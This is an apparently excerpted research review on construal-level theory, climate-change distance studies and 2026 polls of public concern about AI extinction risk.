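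To correct for pleasantness, the researchers used the ratings to calculate how much more pleasant each activity's abstract description was than its concrete one. They then estimated the effect of distance for an activity whose two descriptions were equally pleasant. For social distance, the estimate changed from −0.27 to 0.006, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07. The corrected estimate no longer contradicted the theory, but it didn't support it either.

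The same correction raised the effect for time from 0.08 to 0.12, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.19. This is the best evidence for the theory in the data set, though it is still weak. With an effect of that size, a random person from the "next year" group would score higher on abstraction than a random person from the "tomorrow" group about 53 times in 100. The corrected effects for place and likelihood were both 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero.

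### Objections to the replication

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, the commentary defending the theory, argues that the project fell short of the field's usual standards. It objects that many participants were inattentive, some were answering in a second language, and some translations lost the intended meaning. It also argues that the ways of creating distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with pleasantness, and that the manipulation checks did not test what participants had read. Calderon and colleagues had run analyses that bear on most of these points.

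The team has a fairly good answer to the objection that participants weren't paying attention. Each participant had to pick, from six options, the distance they had been asked to imagine. Overall, 17% chose wrongly, and in the experiment on time more than 21% did. When the team excluded everyone who chose wrongly, the effect for time stayed at 0.08, although the interval now just included zero. The question could have missed people who remembered the date but filled in the form without imagining anything. But for inattention alone to shrink an effect of 0.5 to 0.08, about five people in six would have had to ignore the date, which the form repeated with every activity.

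The objections about language are harder to settle. The team asked for people's nationality but not their first language, so they could not identify everyone who answered in a second language. They compared results across 15 languages and 27 countries and regions and found no evidence that either mattered. Each laboratory had only about 37 people per experiment, so these comparisons could have missed modest differences. But more than a third of the participants were in mostly English-speaking countries, where translation was rarely an issue, and a large effect hidden only by poor translations should have shown up there.

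The commentary has a point about the manipulation checks. The replication team gave them to people who had taken part in one of the other three experiments, so that the answers would not depend on memory of the task. These people rated how distant either "something taking place tomorrow" or "something taking place next year" felt. The ratings differed by 0.98 SD for time and by 1.98 SD for likelihood. This shows that next year sounds further off than tomorrow, but not that people felt any distance while picturing themselves painting a room next year. The replication also left out the original 1998 experiment's opening task, in which people described activities in their own words, and which may have made them more aware of the date. However, laboratories where the checks showed a stronger difference did not find larger effects on abstraction.

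The commentary also reports a reanalysis of some of the team's data and a new replication, both of which show an effect of time on abstraction. This is compatible with Calderon and colleagues' own estimate for time, which was slightly above zero, so the disagreement is mainly about size. A large preregistered experiment in 2021, co-authored by Alison Ledgerwood, who worked on the 2015 meta-analyses, also found an effect of time in the predicted direction, but much smaller than the original. Calderon and colleagues cite research from 2023 suggesting that a modified form gives larger and more reliable effects. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* describes a design in which the same people think about both near and distant events, which makes small differences easier to detect.

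Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the form is a further limitation. It measures whether people think about why or how someone does something, but the theory also predicts that distance makes people use broader categories and think more about causes than effects. A different measure might show more. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions about design and measurement, but it is mainly about how psychologists should revise a theory as evidence accumulates, rather than whether this one has succeeded or failed. That is a reasonable concern here, because the theory has never been definite about how large its effects should be or when they should appear. Calderon and colleagues similarly ask its supporters to specify the conditions under which the effects can be reliably shown.

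None of the objections comes close to justifying the original numbers. Distance in time probably makes people think a little more abstractly, at least as this form measures it. The large experiments give no good reason to believe that distance in place, social relation or likelihood does the same.

### Abstraction and worry

The multilab study tested only whether distance makes thinking more abstract. As Calderon and colleagues state, it did not test whether distance changes people's judgements or behaviour. None of the 25 activities on the form is a catastrophe, and the researchers did not ask participants how worried they were about anything. The most distant date was next year, much sooner than many people expect an AI catastrophe. Soderberg and colleagues found that the effect of time depended on how far apart the two dates were, so a comparison between tomorrow and thirty years from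 now might give a different result.

The result still limits what construal-level theory can explain about worry. If distance changes worry only by making people think abstractly, its effect on worry is roughly its effect on abstraction multiplied by the effect of abstraction on worry. Suppose that thinking one SD more abstractly lowers worry by 0.3 SD, which would be a fairly strong link. If moving a risk from tomorrow to next year makes thinking 0.08 SD more abstract, it would lower worry by 0.024 SD, or about half a point on a scale from 0 to 100 with an SD of 20.

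Earlier experiments reported medium-sized effects of distance on people's judgements and behaviour, and Calderon and colleagues ask how such a small effect on abstraction could have produced them. Publication bias may have inflated these effects too. Or distance may influence judgement through something else, such as discounting or fear, in which case the failure to find more abstract thinking is little evidence against that influence.

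The evidence on moral judgement is mixed. Žeželj and Jokić, in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (2014), ran four large replications to resolve the conflict between Gong and Medin's findings and those of Eyal, Liberman and Trope. They found that distance in time had no systematic effect on how harshly people judged wrongdoing, but social distance had the effect Eyal's team reported. These studies measured how people judged the acts of others, not whether people worry less about a danger, or do less to prevent it, when it seems far away.

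## Surveys and experiments on the perceived distance of climate change

Psychologists have mostly used climate change to study whether distance makes people worry less or do less. They have run surveys and experiments on each of the three parts of the distance claim.

### How near people say it is

The polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed 1,822 people across Britain face to face between January and March 2010. In *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) used the answers to describe each of the four distances separately. They asked about place and social relation in two ways, because someone can believe that climate change will mostly harm distant countries and still expect it to harm their own town.

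| Distance | Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Climate change will mostly affect areas far away from here | 32% | 49% |
| Place | My local area is likely to be affected | 53% | 30% |
| Social relation | It is likely to have a big impact on people like me | 45% | 32% |
| Social relation | It will mostly affect developing countries | 46% | 36% |

Forty-one per cent said that Britain was already feeling the effects of climate change, and very few thought that the effects were more than 50 years away or would never come. But 70% agreed that it was uncertain what those effects would be, and 40% thought the seriousness of climate change was exaggerated.

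In 2010, about half of British people saw climate change as close to home and about a third did not. Yet according to Grist, other writers had cited the paper more than 1,300 times by 2023, often as if it had found that people see climate change as distant. The paper's presentation may have encouraged this misreading. The University of Nottingham's press release, *Climate change message needs to be closer to home to hit home* (2012), quoted Spence as saying that people are more likely to act sustainably "if we make it more real". In the abstract, Spence and colleagues also wrote that their findings clearly supported messages that reduce perceived distance, although the survey had not tested any messages.

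The evidence that people see climate change as near has grown since then. Van Valkengoed and colleagues examined 27 opinion polls from around the world for their 2023 review. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) reports that 12 of these polls showed a consistent majority who believed that climate change was already happening or would happen within a few years, both in their country and in their local area. This belief is not new, as 48% of respondents to a 1997 Gallup poll thought that climate change was already happening.

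The size of the majority depends a lot on the question. Grist describes a 2019 poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries in which nearly 70% said that climate change threatened their country within the next 20 years, but only 41% called the threat very serious. In one poll that Reynolds describes, 82% of European, 76% of American and 98% of Chinese respondents said that climate change was affecting their everyday lives. In a British poll, only 21% said that it had already affected them significantly. Someone who has noticed warmer summers could honestly say that climate change affects their everyday life but has not affected them significantly.

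DeSmog's *Majority of People in Britain Accept Climate Change is 'Happening Right Now'* (2017) describes a survey in France, Germany, Norway and Britain. In Britain, 86% agreed that climate change was happening, but only 45% thought it would affect people like them, almost the same share as in 2010. Most respondents across the four countries expected other countries to suffer more than their own. This perceived distance may well be accurate. Spence and colleagues point out that poorer countries probably face worse effects and have less money to deal with them.

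People describe climate change as more distant when they answer in their own words. In one of the studies that Keller and colleagues reviewed, people wrote ten statements about climate change, and many described it as far away, most often geographically. In another, people sorted and ranked pictures, and they associated climate change most strongly with distant, abstract images, although pictures of local events stirred stronger emotions. Someone could therefore tell a pollster that climate change is already affecting their town and still think first of a polar bear when a friend mentions it. Van Valkengoed and colleagues relied on polls, whose direct questions reveal less about what comes to mind unprompted.

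### Whether feeling distant goes with doing less

Spence and colleagues also found that people reported more concern about climate change if they expected it to arrive soon and to affect their local area and people like them, and if they were more certain about it. Together, the distance measures explained about 54% of the variation in concern, which is a very strong relationship for a survey.

But the strength of this relationship comes partly from overlap between the questions about distance and those about concern. Spence and colleagues measured distance in likelihood by asking four questions: whether climate change is really happening, whether humans cause it, whether scientists agree about it and whether people exaggerate it. Someone who thinks the whole subject is exaggerated will naturally say they are not very concerned.

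The same difficulty affects the result for action. The team combined nine answers into a single distance score, and people with higher scores were less prepared to cut their energy use. The coefficient shrank from −0.57 to −0.14 when the team controlled for concern, as would be expected if distance lowers concern and low concern discourages action. However, four of the nine answers were the answers about scepticism, which could produce much of this pattern by themselves.

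One kind of distance had the opposite association. People who thought that climate change would mostly affect developing countries were more willing to cut their energy use, even after the team controlled for concern. Reynolds describes a similar result from the 2023 review, in which people who expected serious consequences for society but few for themselves strongly supported climate policies, particularly if they thought that developing countries would suffer. Perhaps they felt responsible for people who had done little to cause the problem. Or people who know about the effects on poorer countries may know more about climate change in general and have cared about it from the start. Either way, believing that a danger will mostly fall on strangers doesn't reliably make people indifferent to it.

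Some of the studies that van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed found less climate action among people who saw climate change as distant, some found more, and some found no relationship. According to the literature review in the German study *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation*, however, surveys consistently link greater geographic and social distance to less willingness to act, and only experiments have mixed results. The choice of survey question may explain part of the disagreement between the two reviews. Surveys that ask whether climate change will harm the respondent's own area will tend to link distance to inaction, while those that ask whether it will mostly harm poorer countries may link distance to action, as Spence's did.

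Worry can also cause distance. Keller and colleagues describe interviews in which residents of a flood-prone area sometimes deliberately distanced themselves from consequences that overwhelmed them. A questionnaire might record such people as distant from the problem without showing that fear had led them to distance themselves.

### Messages that bring climate change closer

Guides for scientists, health workers, government staff and astronauts often advise making climate change feel local. According to Grist, van Valkengoed and colleagues found that only 6% of the guides giving this advice mentioned that it lacked solid evidence.

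Brügger, Morton and Dessai knew of four relevant experiments when they wrote *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* in 2016. In one of these, *Framing and communicating climate change*, Spence and Pidgeon gave 161 people a text, a flood map and photographs of flooding, set in either Britain or continental Europe. The British version had no effect on attitudes to cutting emissions. Shwom and colleagues compared regional with national information, and Schoenefeld and McCauley compared local with global information. Neither team found a difference in support for climate policy.

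In the fourth experiment, Scannell and Gifford found that people who saw a poster about local effects were more engaged with climate change than people who saw no poster, while a poster about distant effects made no difference. But they did not compare the two kinds of poster directly. The distant poster was about rising sea levels, while some of the local ones were about forest fires or beetle infestations, so the type of damage may have mattered more than where it happened.

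Brügger, Morton and Dessai then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 80 psychology students at a British university read about the causes and consequences of climate change. One version mentioned the UK three times, and the other used phrases such as "all over the world" in the same places. On a scale from 1 to 5, support for policies to cut emissions averaged 3.58 in the UK group and 3.54 in the world group, and the students' own intentions to cut emissions averaged 3.43 in both. Support for adapting to climate change did not differ either. This is weak evidence that distance has no effect, because changing three phrases can hardly make a danger feel much closer, and groups of about 40 are too small to rule out an effect of half a standard deviation.

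The second experiment was stronger. Its 330 participants, all living in the UK, read a text that named either the UK or the world more than 20 times. They also watched either a frightening or a calm version of a three-minute video about climate change. The frightening version had dramatic music and showed a car swept away by water and dead cattle on dry land. The effect sizes below are calculated from the reported means and standard deviations.

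| Measure | UK text | World text | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| How distant climate change felt | 3.33 | 3.59 | −0.19 |
| Perceived risk to oneself and one's area | 3.49 | 3.31 | 0.25 |
| Support for policies to cut emissions | 3.37 | 3.36 | 0.01 |
| Intention to cut one's own emissions | 3.40 | 3.45 | −0.07 |

People who read about the UK rated the risk to themselves and their area as slightly higher, but they were no more willing to act. With 330 people, a true effect on policy support much above 0.2 is unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. The UK text also made climate change feel only slightly closer, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that local wording has little effect on willingness to act than that perceived closeness has little effect.

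The frightening video raised fear by about 0.6 SD, but people who watched it did not see greater risks, support more policies or intend to do more than people who watched the calm one. This is some evidence against the view that feelings drive people's responses to risk, though not decisive, because fear from a three-minute video may fade too quickly to change what people want.

Brügger and his colleagues expected the UK text to make people rely more on their fear when deciding whether to act, without changing how willing they were to act. They found some support for this, as the link between reported fear and how much people intended to do was more than twice as strong among those who read the UK text as among those who read the world text. But the pattern disappeared when the team compared the frightening and calm videos, so the support for the prediction is only correlational.

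Van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed 30 studies that tried to increase climate action by making climate change feel closer. Grist reports that more than 80% of them found no evidence that this worked. Counting successes and failures is a crude method, because a small study can easily miss a small effect, but the count is still good evidence against a large and dependable effect.

Keller and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Hine and Marks in which reducing distance increased action, another in which it reduced action, and a third in which it had no effect. An experiment by Soliman and colleagues may help explain when closeness matters. According to *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, neither making future effects feel imminent nor telling people about social norms led them to behave more sustainably on its own, but when the researchers combined the two, people intended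 to do more and reported doing more in the following weeks. Perhaps a sense of nearness affects people only if they believe that others are acting too. But this is one experiment, and an interaction between two treatments that each failed separately needs to be replicated.

Making something feel near is difficult. *Whose house is on fire*, by Seger, Burkardt and colleagues, reports experiments that presented climate change as closer in time and closer socially, with inconsistent effects on how distant it felt to people.

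### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

The largest test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), compared 11 interventions that might increase support for climate action. The team chose them from 36 proposals received through an open call to researchers around the world. They analysed data from 59,440 people in 63 countries, about 5,000 per intervention. A comparison group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

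Donald Hine, one of the researchers behind the Jones experiment, helped design the intervention on psychological distance. Participants read that climate change was already affecting every region of the world, and then about two recent disasters in their region. Americans read about the 2021 heat wave and Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. Participants then picked the parts of their lives that climate change affects from a list that included food production and mental health, and learned that the correct answer was all of them. They then wrote a few sentences about how the consequences would affect them, their friends and family and their community, imagining that the consequences were happening that day.

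The researchers measured four outcomes, and the results differed a great deal between them.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Result of the distance intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that climate change is real, caused by humans and a serious threat (0 to 100) | The distance intervention | Rose by 2.3 points (94% credible region 1.6 to 2.9) |
| Support for nine climate policies (0 to 100) | Writing a letter to a child who will read it as an adult: up 2.6 points | Rose among people with moderate to high belief, but sceptics barely changed |
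| Willingness to share a climate message on social media | Alarming facts about the consequences: up 12.1% | Almost every intervention raised it |
| Pages of a tedious number-checking task, each of which paid for a real tree (0 to 8) | None | Fell |

The largest gain in belief was small, at 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Average belief was already about 86, which left little room for an increase, and the distance intervention worked best among people who were unsure. It also raised belief among people who started below 35, which is unusual for a climate message. The leading interventions had much stronger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and other rich Western countries than in the whole sample.

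Of the four outcomes, only the tree task required effort. Participants searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one, and could stop whenever they liked. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for how long each intervention took, five interventions increased the number of trees planted, but the distance intervention did not. Another possible reason for the reduction, they suggest, is that vivid consequences can make planting a few trees seem futile.

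Even the result for belief is hard to attribute to distance. The intervention gave people scientific claims, reminded them of frightening disasters, corrected their answers in a quiz and asked them to write about their families. None of the four outcomes measured how near climate change felt, so the researchers cannot show that a greater sense of closeness increased belief. The comparison group also read nothing about climate change, but several other interventions provided climate information and barely changed belief, so it is unlikely that just any information would have had the same effect.

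### Defences, newer evidence and problems of measurement

Supporters of the distance account have used the 63-country study to answer the 2023 review. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* notes that, of the 11 interventions, the distance intervention strengthened belief in climate change the most. It argues that the letter, which increased policy support the most, also reduced distance, because the writer addresses someone from a later generation. On this view, people still see climate change as distant in several ways, and messages that bring it closer are still worth using.

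This is a fair argument for continuing to study such messages, but even the best of the 11 effects was small. The letter could also have increased support through pride or guilt, not only by reducing distance, because it asked people to tell a family in 2055 about everything they had done for the planet and how they wanted to be remembered. The argument also doesn't address tree planting, which both interventions appeared to reduce.

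*Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* tested several interventions of the same kinds. Those targeting distance and system justification (the latter presented climate change as a threat to the national way of life in the 63-country study) consistently increased people's motivation to make an effort against climate change. This conflicts with the result of the tree task, which may have depended on how long the interventions took or on the task itself. The researchers did not measure how distant participants felt, and recommend that future work do so. The study therefore strengthens the evidence that this package of facts, disasters and personal writing can motivate people, but not that it does so by changing how distant climate change feels.

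*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* describes a tournament of interventions in which feedback on people's carbon footprints, which major environmental agencies promote, failed to change behaviour even though the information was about their own lives. Another recent paper, *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement*, describes the evidence on distance as mixed and examines whether the effect of distance depends on people's values.

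Some of the confusion comes from how researchers ask about distance. Keller and colleagues reviewed 25 questionnaire studies and found that some specified a number of years, while others used phrases such as "distant future", which people can interpret differently. Many asked whether impacts would be felt mostly nearby or mostly far away. Someone who expects terrible effects both at home and abroad has no good answer, and may be recorded as seeing climate change as distant because they disagree that the effects will be mostly local.

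More than half of these studies also combined several dimensions into a single score, which can hide cases where the dimensions work against one another. In Spence's data, for example, the belief that developing countries would suffer most was unrelated to how soon people expected effects in Britain, and it was the only measure on which greater perceived distance went with greater willingness to act.

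Wang and colleagues also criticize earlier studies of climate change for often treating abstract thinking and psychological distance as the same thing, so they measured the two separately. The distinction matters more now that the large replications have found so little connection between them.

Researchers can also separate distance from denial by not asking deniers about distance. The survey behind *Emotional reactions to climate change*, which covered France, Germany, Norway and Britain, skipped the questions about geographical and social distance for people who said there was no such thing as climate change. Their answers therefore could not inflate the link between these two kinds of distance and a lack of feeling about climate change. Milder doubters still answered the questions, so this only reduced the problem.

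Keller and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether distance is a lasting belief or a passing state of mind. Survey researchers treat it as a lasting belief, while experimenters treat it as something a text can change in a few minutes. If it is mostly a belief based on years of news and weather, a leaflet's failure to change it is little evidence of what would happen if it did change.

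### What carries over to AI

In UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), cognitive psychologist Ben Newell says that the share of Australians who were very concerned about climate change rose from 24% to 42% between 2018 and 2022. He thinks the bushfires of 2019 and 2020 were almost certainly part of the reason, but he doubts that calling this a reduction in psychological distance adds anything to our understanding. The fires were near, but they were also deadly, frightening and constantly in the news. He finds the idea of distance useful for starting a conversation, but would rather focus on persuading people that they can act and that their actions will work.

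Climate communicators can make climate change feel near by pointing to events that have already happened in their audience's region, and the distance intervention in the 63-country study depended on such events. No AI takeover has happened, so a writer who wants one to seem near has to use a forecast, a fictional scenario or a smaller incident. Readers can dismiss any of these more easily than a Houston resident can dismiss Hurricane Harvey. Gradual AI harms are closer to the climate case because a writer can point to a particular school or workplace, although the cause will often be disputed.

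Geographic distance is also less useful for AI. Most of the experiments here compared local with distant effects, which makes sense for floods and fires but not for human extinction. Comparing dates is more relevant, but climate researchers have done it less often. Opinions about AI catastrophe are also newer than those about climate change, and probably less settled. Since the distance intervention changed belief most among people who were unsure, a similar message about AI might have a larger effect, but it might fade sooner.

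The tree task shows why experiments on AI should measure something that takes participants' time or money, as well as what they say they believe. If the climate researchers had measured only belief, the distance intervention would have looked like the most successful of the 11.

The climate evidence also suggests caution about telling people that the public doesn't care. Van Valkengoed told Grist that people may do less about climate change if they think others see it as a distant problem. The same could happen with AI if writers keep saying that nobody takes the danger seriously. The evidence for this worry is thin, however. One of the 11 interventions told participants what share of their country or region considered climate change a global emergency. It had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing, and it reduced the number of trees participants planted.

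## Polls on how much people worry about AI catastrophe and how they rank it

Climate pollsters have often asked people how near the danger seems. Pollsters who ask about AI catastrophe have mostly asked how worried people are. In 2026, many people said they were worried about it, but far fewer named it when asked what mattered most.

### Concern in the autumn of 2026

In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

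Two weeks earlier, the polling firm Public First had put a similar question to 2,064 adults for the news organisation Politico. Seventeen per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63% (Express Tribune, 2026, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

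Some of the 73% were probably thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government using AI rather than a system that escapes human control. In a September YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. When Quinnipiac asked its respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

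In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of respondents saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Higher shares saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), the loss of many jobs (65%) and people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%).

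Nearly twice as many people saw a high risk that AI would make people lose the ability to decide for themselves as saw a high risk that it would cause extinction. Such a loss is a gradual harm, and Li and colleagues argued that slow harms get neglected. People don't seem to neglect this one once a pollster has described it to them. But they may have been judging only how likely it is, and someone can think extinction much less likely and still far worse.

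Most people also support action. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked what American AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. These answers don't fit the pattern that construal-level theory implied was possible, in which people worry about extinction in general but object to every practical measure. However, no question mentioned a personal sacrifice, such as losing a tool the respondent uses at work. Most people in the CBS poll also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI development completely.

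### How the wording changes the figures

Some polls have produced much lower figures. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In a YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, but the question did not name AI.

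| Poll | What it asked about | Broad measure | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate | 37% significant or almost certain |
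| ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | – | 33% high risk |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | – |
| YouGov | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned | 14% very concerned |

The broad measures range from 27% to 73%, and much of the difference probably comes from how strong a claim people had to accept. People can agree that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival without believing that it will. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, and the most common was about 1%. A person who thinks the chance is 15% can say they are somewhat concerned, call the risk moderate and deny that extinction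 is likely, without contradicting themselves.

The shares giving the strongest answer in the three autumn polls are much closer, at 38%, 37% and 33%. About a third of Americans seem seriously worried, and another quarter to a third will say they are worried if the question sets a low bar. The agreement may be partly luck, since the three questions were different.

Even a plain question about concern is ambiguous. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises YouGov's usual wording because people asked how concerned they are about AI ending the human race may answer based on how likely they think it is or how bad it would be. Nearly everyone who answers the second way should say "very concerned", whether they expect the catastrophe next year or never, so their answers can't be used to judge how distant it seems to them.

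### Concern since 2023 and the split by ideology

YouGov has asked that question several times, so its polls are the best guide to how concern has changed. In November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). A year later, 36% of 1,110 adults were, in a survey with almost the same wording (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*). YouGov (2025) found that concern had risen again since March 2025.

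The seven-point fall is about twice the margin of error for two polls of this size. If concern rose simply because AGI was getting closer, it would not have fallen in a year when any expected date came a year nearer. Hyperbolic discounting could explain steady concern while the danger is decades away, but not a drop. The amount of news coverage may matter more.

Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026.

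Other polls show partisan gaps of different sizes. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain". CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow party.

The political split is smaller or absent on AI in general. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. Clearer Thinking, which studied 16 worries about AI, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern.

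The split over extinction is hard to explain by distance alone. Liberals and conservatives have lived through the same years of AI progress, and an AI catastrophe would reach both at the same time. If a catastrophe getting closer were enough to raise concern, conservatives should have become more concerned too. Concern may instead depend on how near the danger feels, and it may have come to feel nearer only to liberals, but that difference would still need explaining.

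People may take their level of concern about AI from politicians they trust, then judge the danger to be near or distant to match. Wang and colleagues suspected something similar of climate sceptics. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC's report, while *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wants to "pump the brakes". If people do follow their politicians, a message that makes AI catastrophe seem nearer may have little effect on those whose party tells them not to worry. But Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have all called for slower development, so conservatives have also heard warnings from outside the Democratic Party.

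None of these polls can show which came first. A survey could get closer by asking the same people several times about their politics, their concern, how likely they think the catastrophe is, and when they expect it.

### What people name without prompting

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. It offers no list, so the answers are a good measure of what is on people's minds. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone, and fewer than 0.5% gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology".

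The share was 1% in August and September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership as the most important problem, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. In Gallup's poll of 4–19 November, after the midterm elections, about 20% named the cost of living and 16% the economy in general, according to UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*.

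Gallup's categories could hide some concern about AI. An answer about AI taking people's jobs might be counted under unemployment, although only 1% of answers were in that category in September. The wording matters more, because Gallup asks about problems facing "this country today", and someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2040 could reasonably name something else. Climate change and the environment also got 1% in September, after decades of campaigning. Slow or global dangers often get few mentions, so the figure for AI doesn't need an explanation specific to AI.

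The economy also comes first elsewhere. Gallup asked a similar question in 107 countries, and its report *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) lists the economy, work, governance and safety as the leading answers. According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), 23% named the economy in the median country, more than double the share for any other subject.

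Jain's poll is especially useful because the same voters answered questions about both extinction and priorities. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, including 25% who left AI out of their top two and 2% who included it. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. The published figures are rounded, so the true gap could be larger or zero, but about nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction put two other issues first.

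Someone who calls extinction likely does not see it as distant in likelihood, yet these voters hardly gave AI more priority than the others did, which is evidence against one version of the distance explanation. Jain reports no dates, so they could still see extinction as distant in time. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. This fits their argument, although voters may simply think more jobs are at risk there. Other voters may rank AI low because they don't believe any politician can do much about it.

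In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list, without giving them options, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An AI model sorted the answers, and people then checked them. After weighting the sample to match the population, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, 58% climate change, 42% nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, had earlier asked a similar open question and found that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI.

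When YouGov asked British people in 2023 to choose up to three possible causes from a list, 17% chose AI. Most people seem to have picked only two, whereas nearly everyone in the open survey gave three answers. The open question should therefore have raised every figure. The figure for climate change did rise, from 38% to 58%, but the figure for AI nearly halved. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once they see it on a list, which would be low salience, or that they may think of it but worry about looking silly, which would not.

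Allowing only three answers also distorts the results. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, seemed the most likely to name AI. Rethink Priorities suspects this is because they named climate change less often, which left them an answer for another issue. The survey is also two years old, and British people may have heard much more about AI since then.

### Ranking AI against other issues

AI ranks much higher on some lists. Chapman University in California asks Americans every year how much they fear a wide range of things. In the 2026 survey, fear that AI would harm the political process ranked third and fear that it would hurt the economy ranked seventh, both above climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). About half of the 1,221 respondents were afraid or very afraid of each.

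According to Marketplace, fears about AI reached the survey's top ten for the first time in 2026. But Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that 2026 was also the first year the survey asked specifically about AI, so the ranking cannot show that fear of AI has grown. The two AI fears in the top ten are about politics and the economy rather than extinction.

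AI also ranked well behind the economy and living costs as a voting issue in an AP-NORC survey before the 3 November midterm elections, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Voters may still find AI frightening even if it doesn't decide their vote.

An issue can seem much more important when a poll lists it than when people have to name it themselves. Climate change barely registered on Gallup's open question, but when Gallup asked registered voters in October to rate 11 issues, 29% called it extremely important to their vote, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. That was still the lowest score of the 11.

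Polling on the national debt suggests another reason why an issue may get low priority. *Poll* (Rowland, 2026) describes an October survey of 2,527 registered voters who chose their top three issues from a list of 21. Inflation got 46%, and the national debt and government spending got 13%, in a year when the government spent more on interest than on defence. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland that people feel price rises immediately, while the debt is "more abstract". This sounds like construal-level theory, but the interest payments are neither far off nor unlikely. People notice price rises when they fill the car with petrol, but they have no similar moment of noticing the debt. A gradual AI harm that is already under way could lack such a moment too.

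### Polls taken after alarming news

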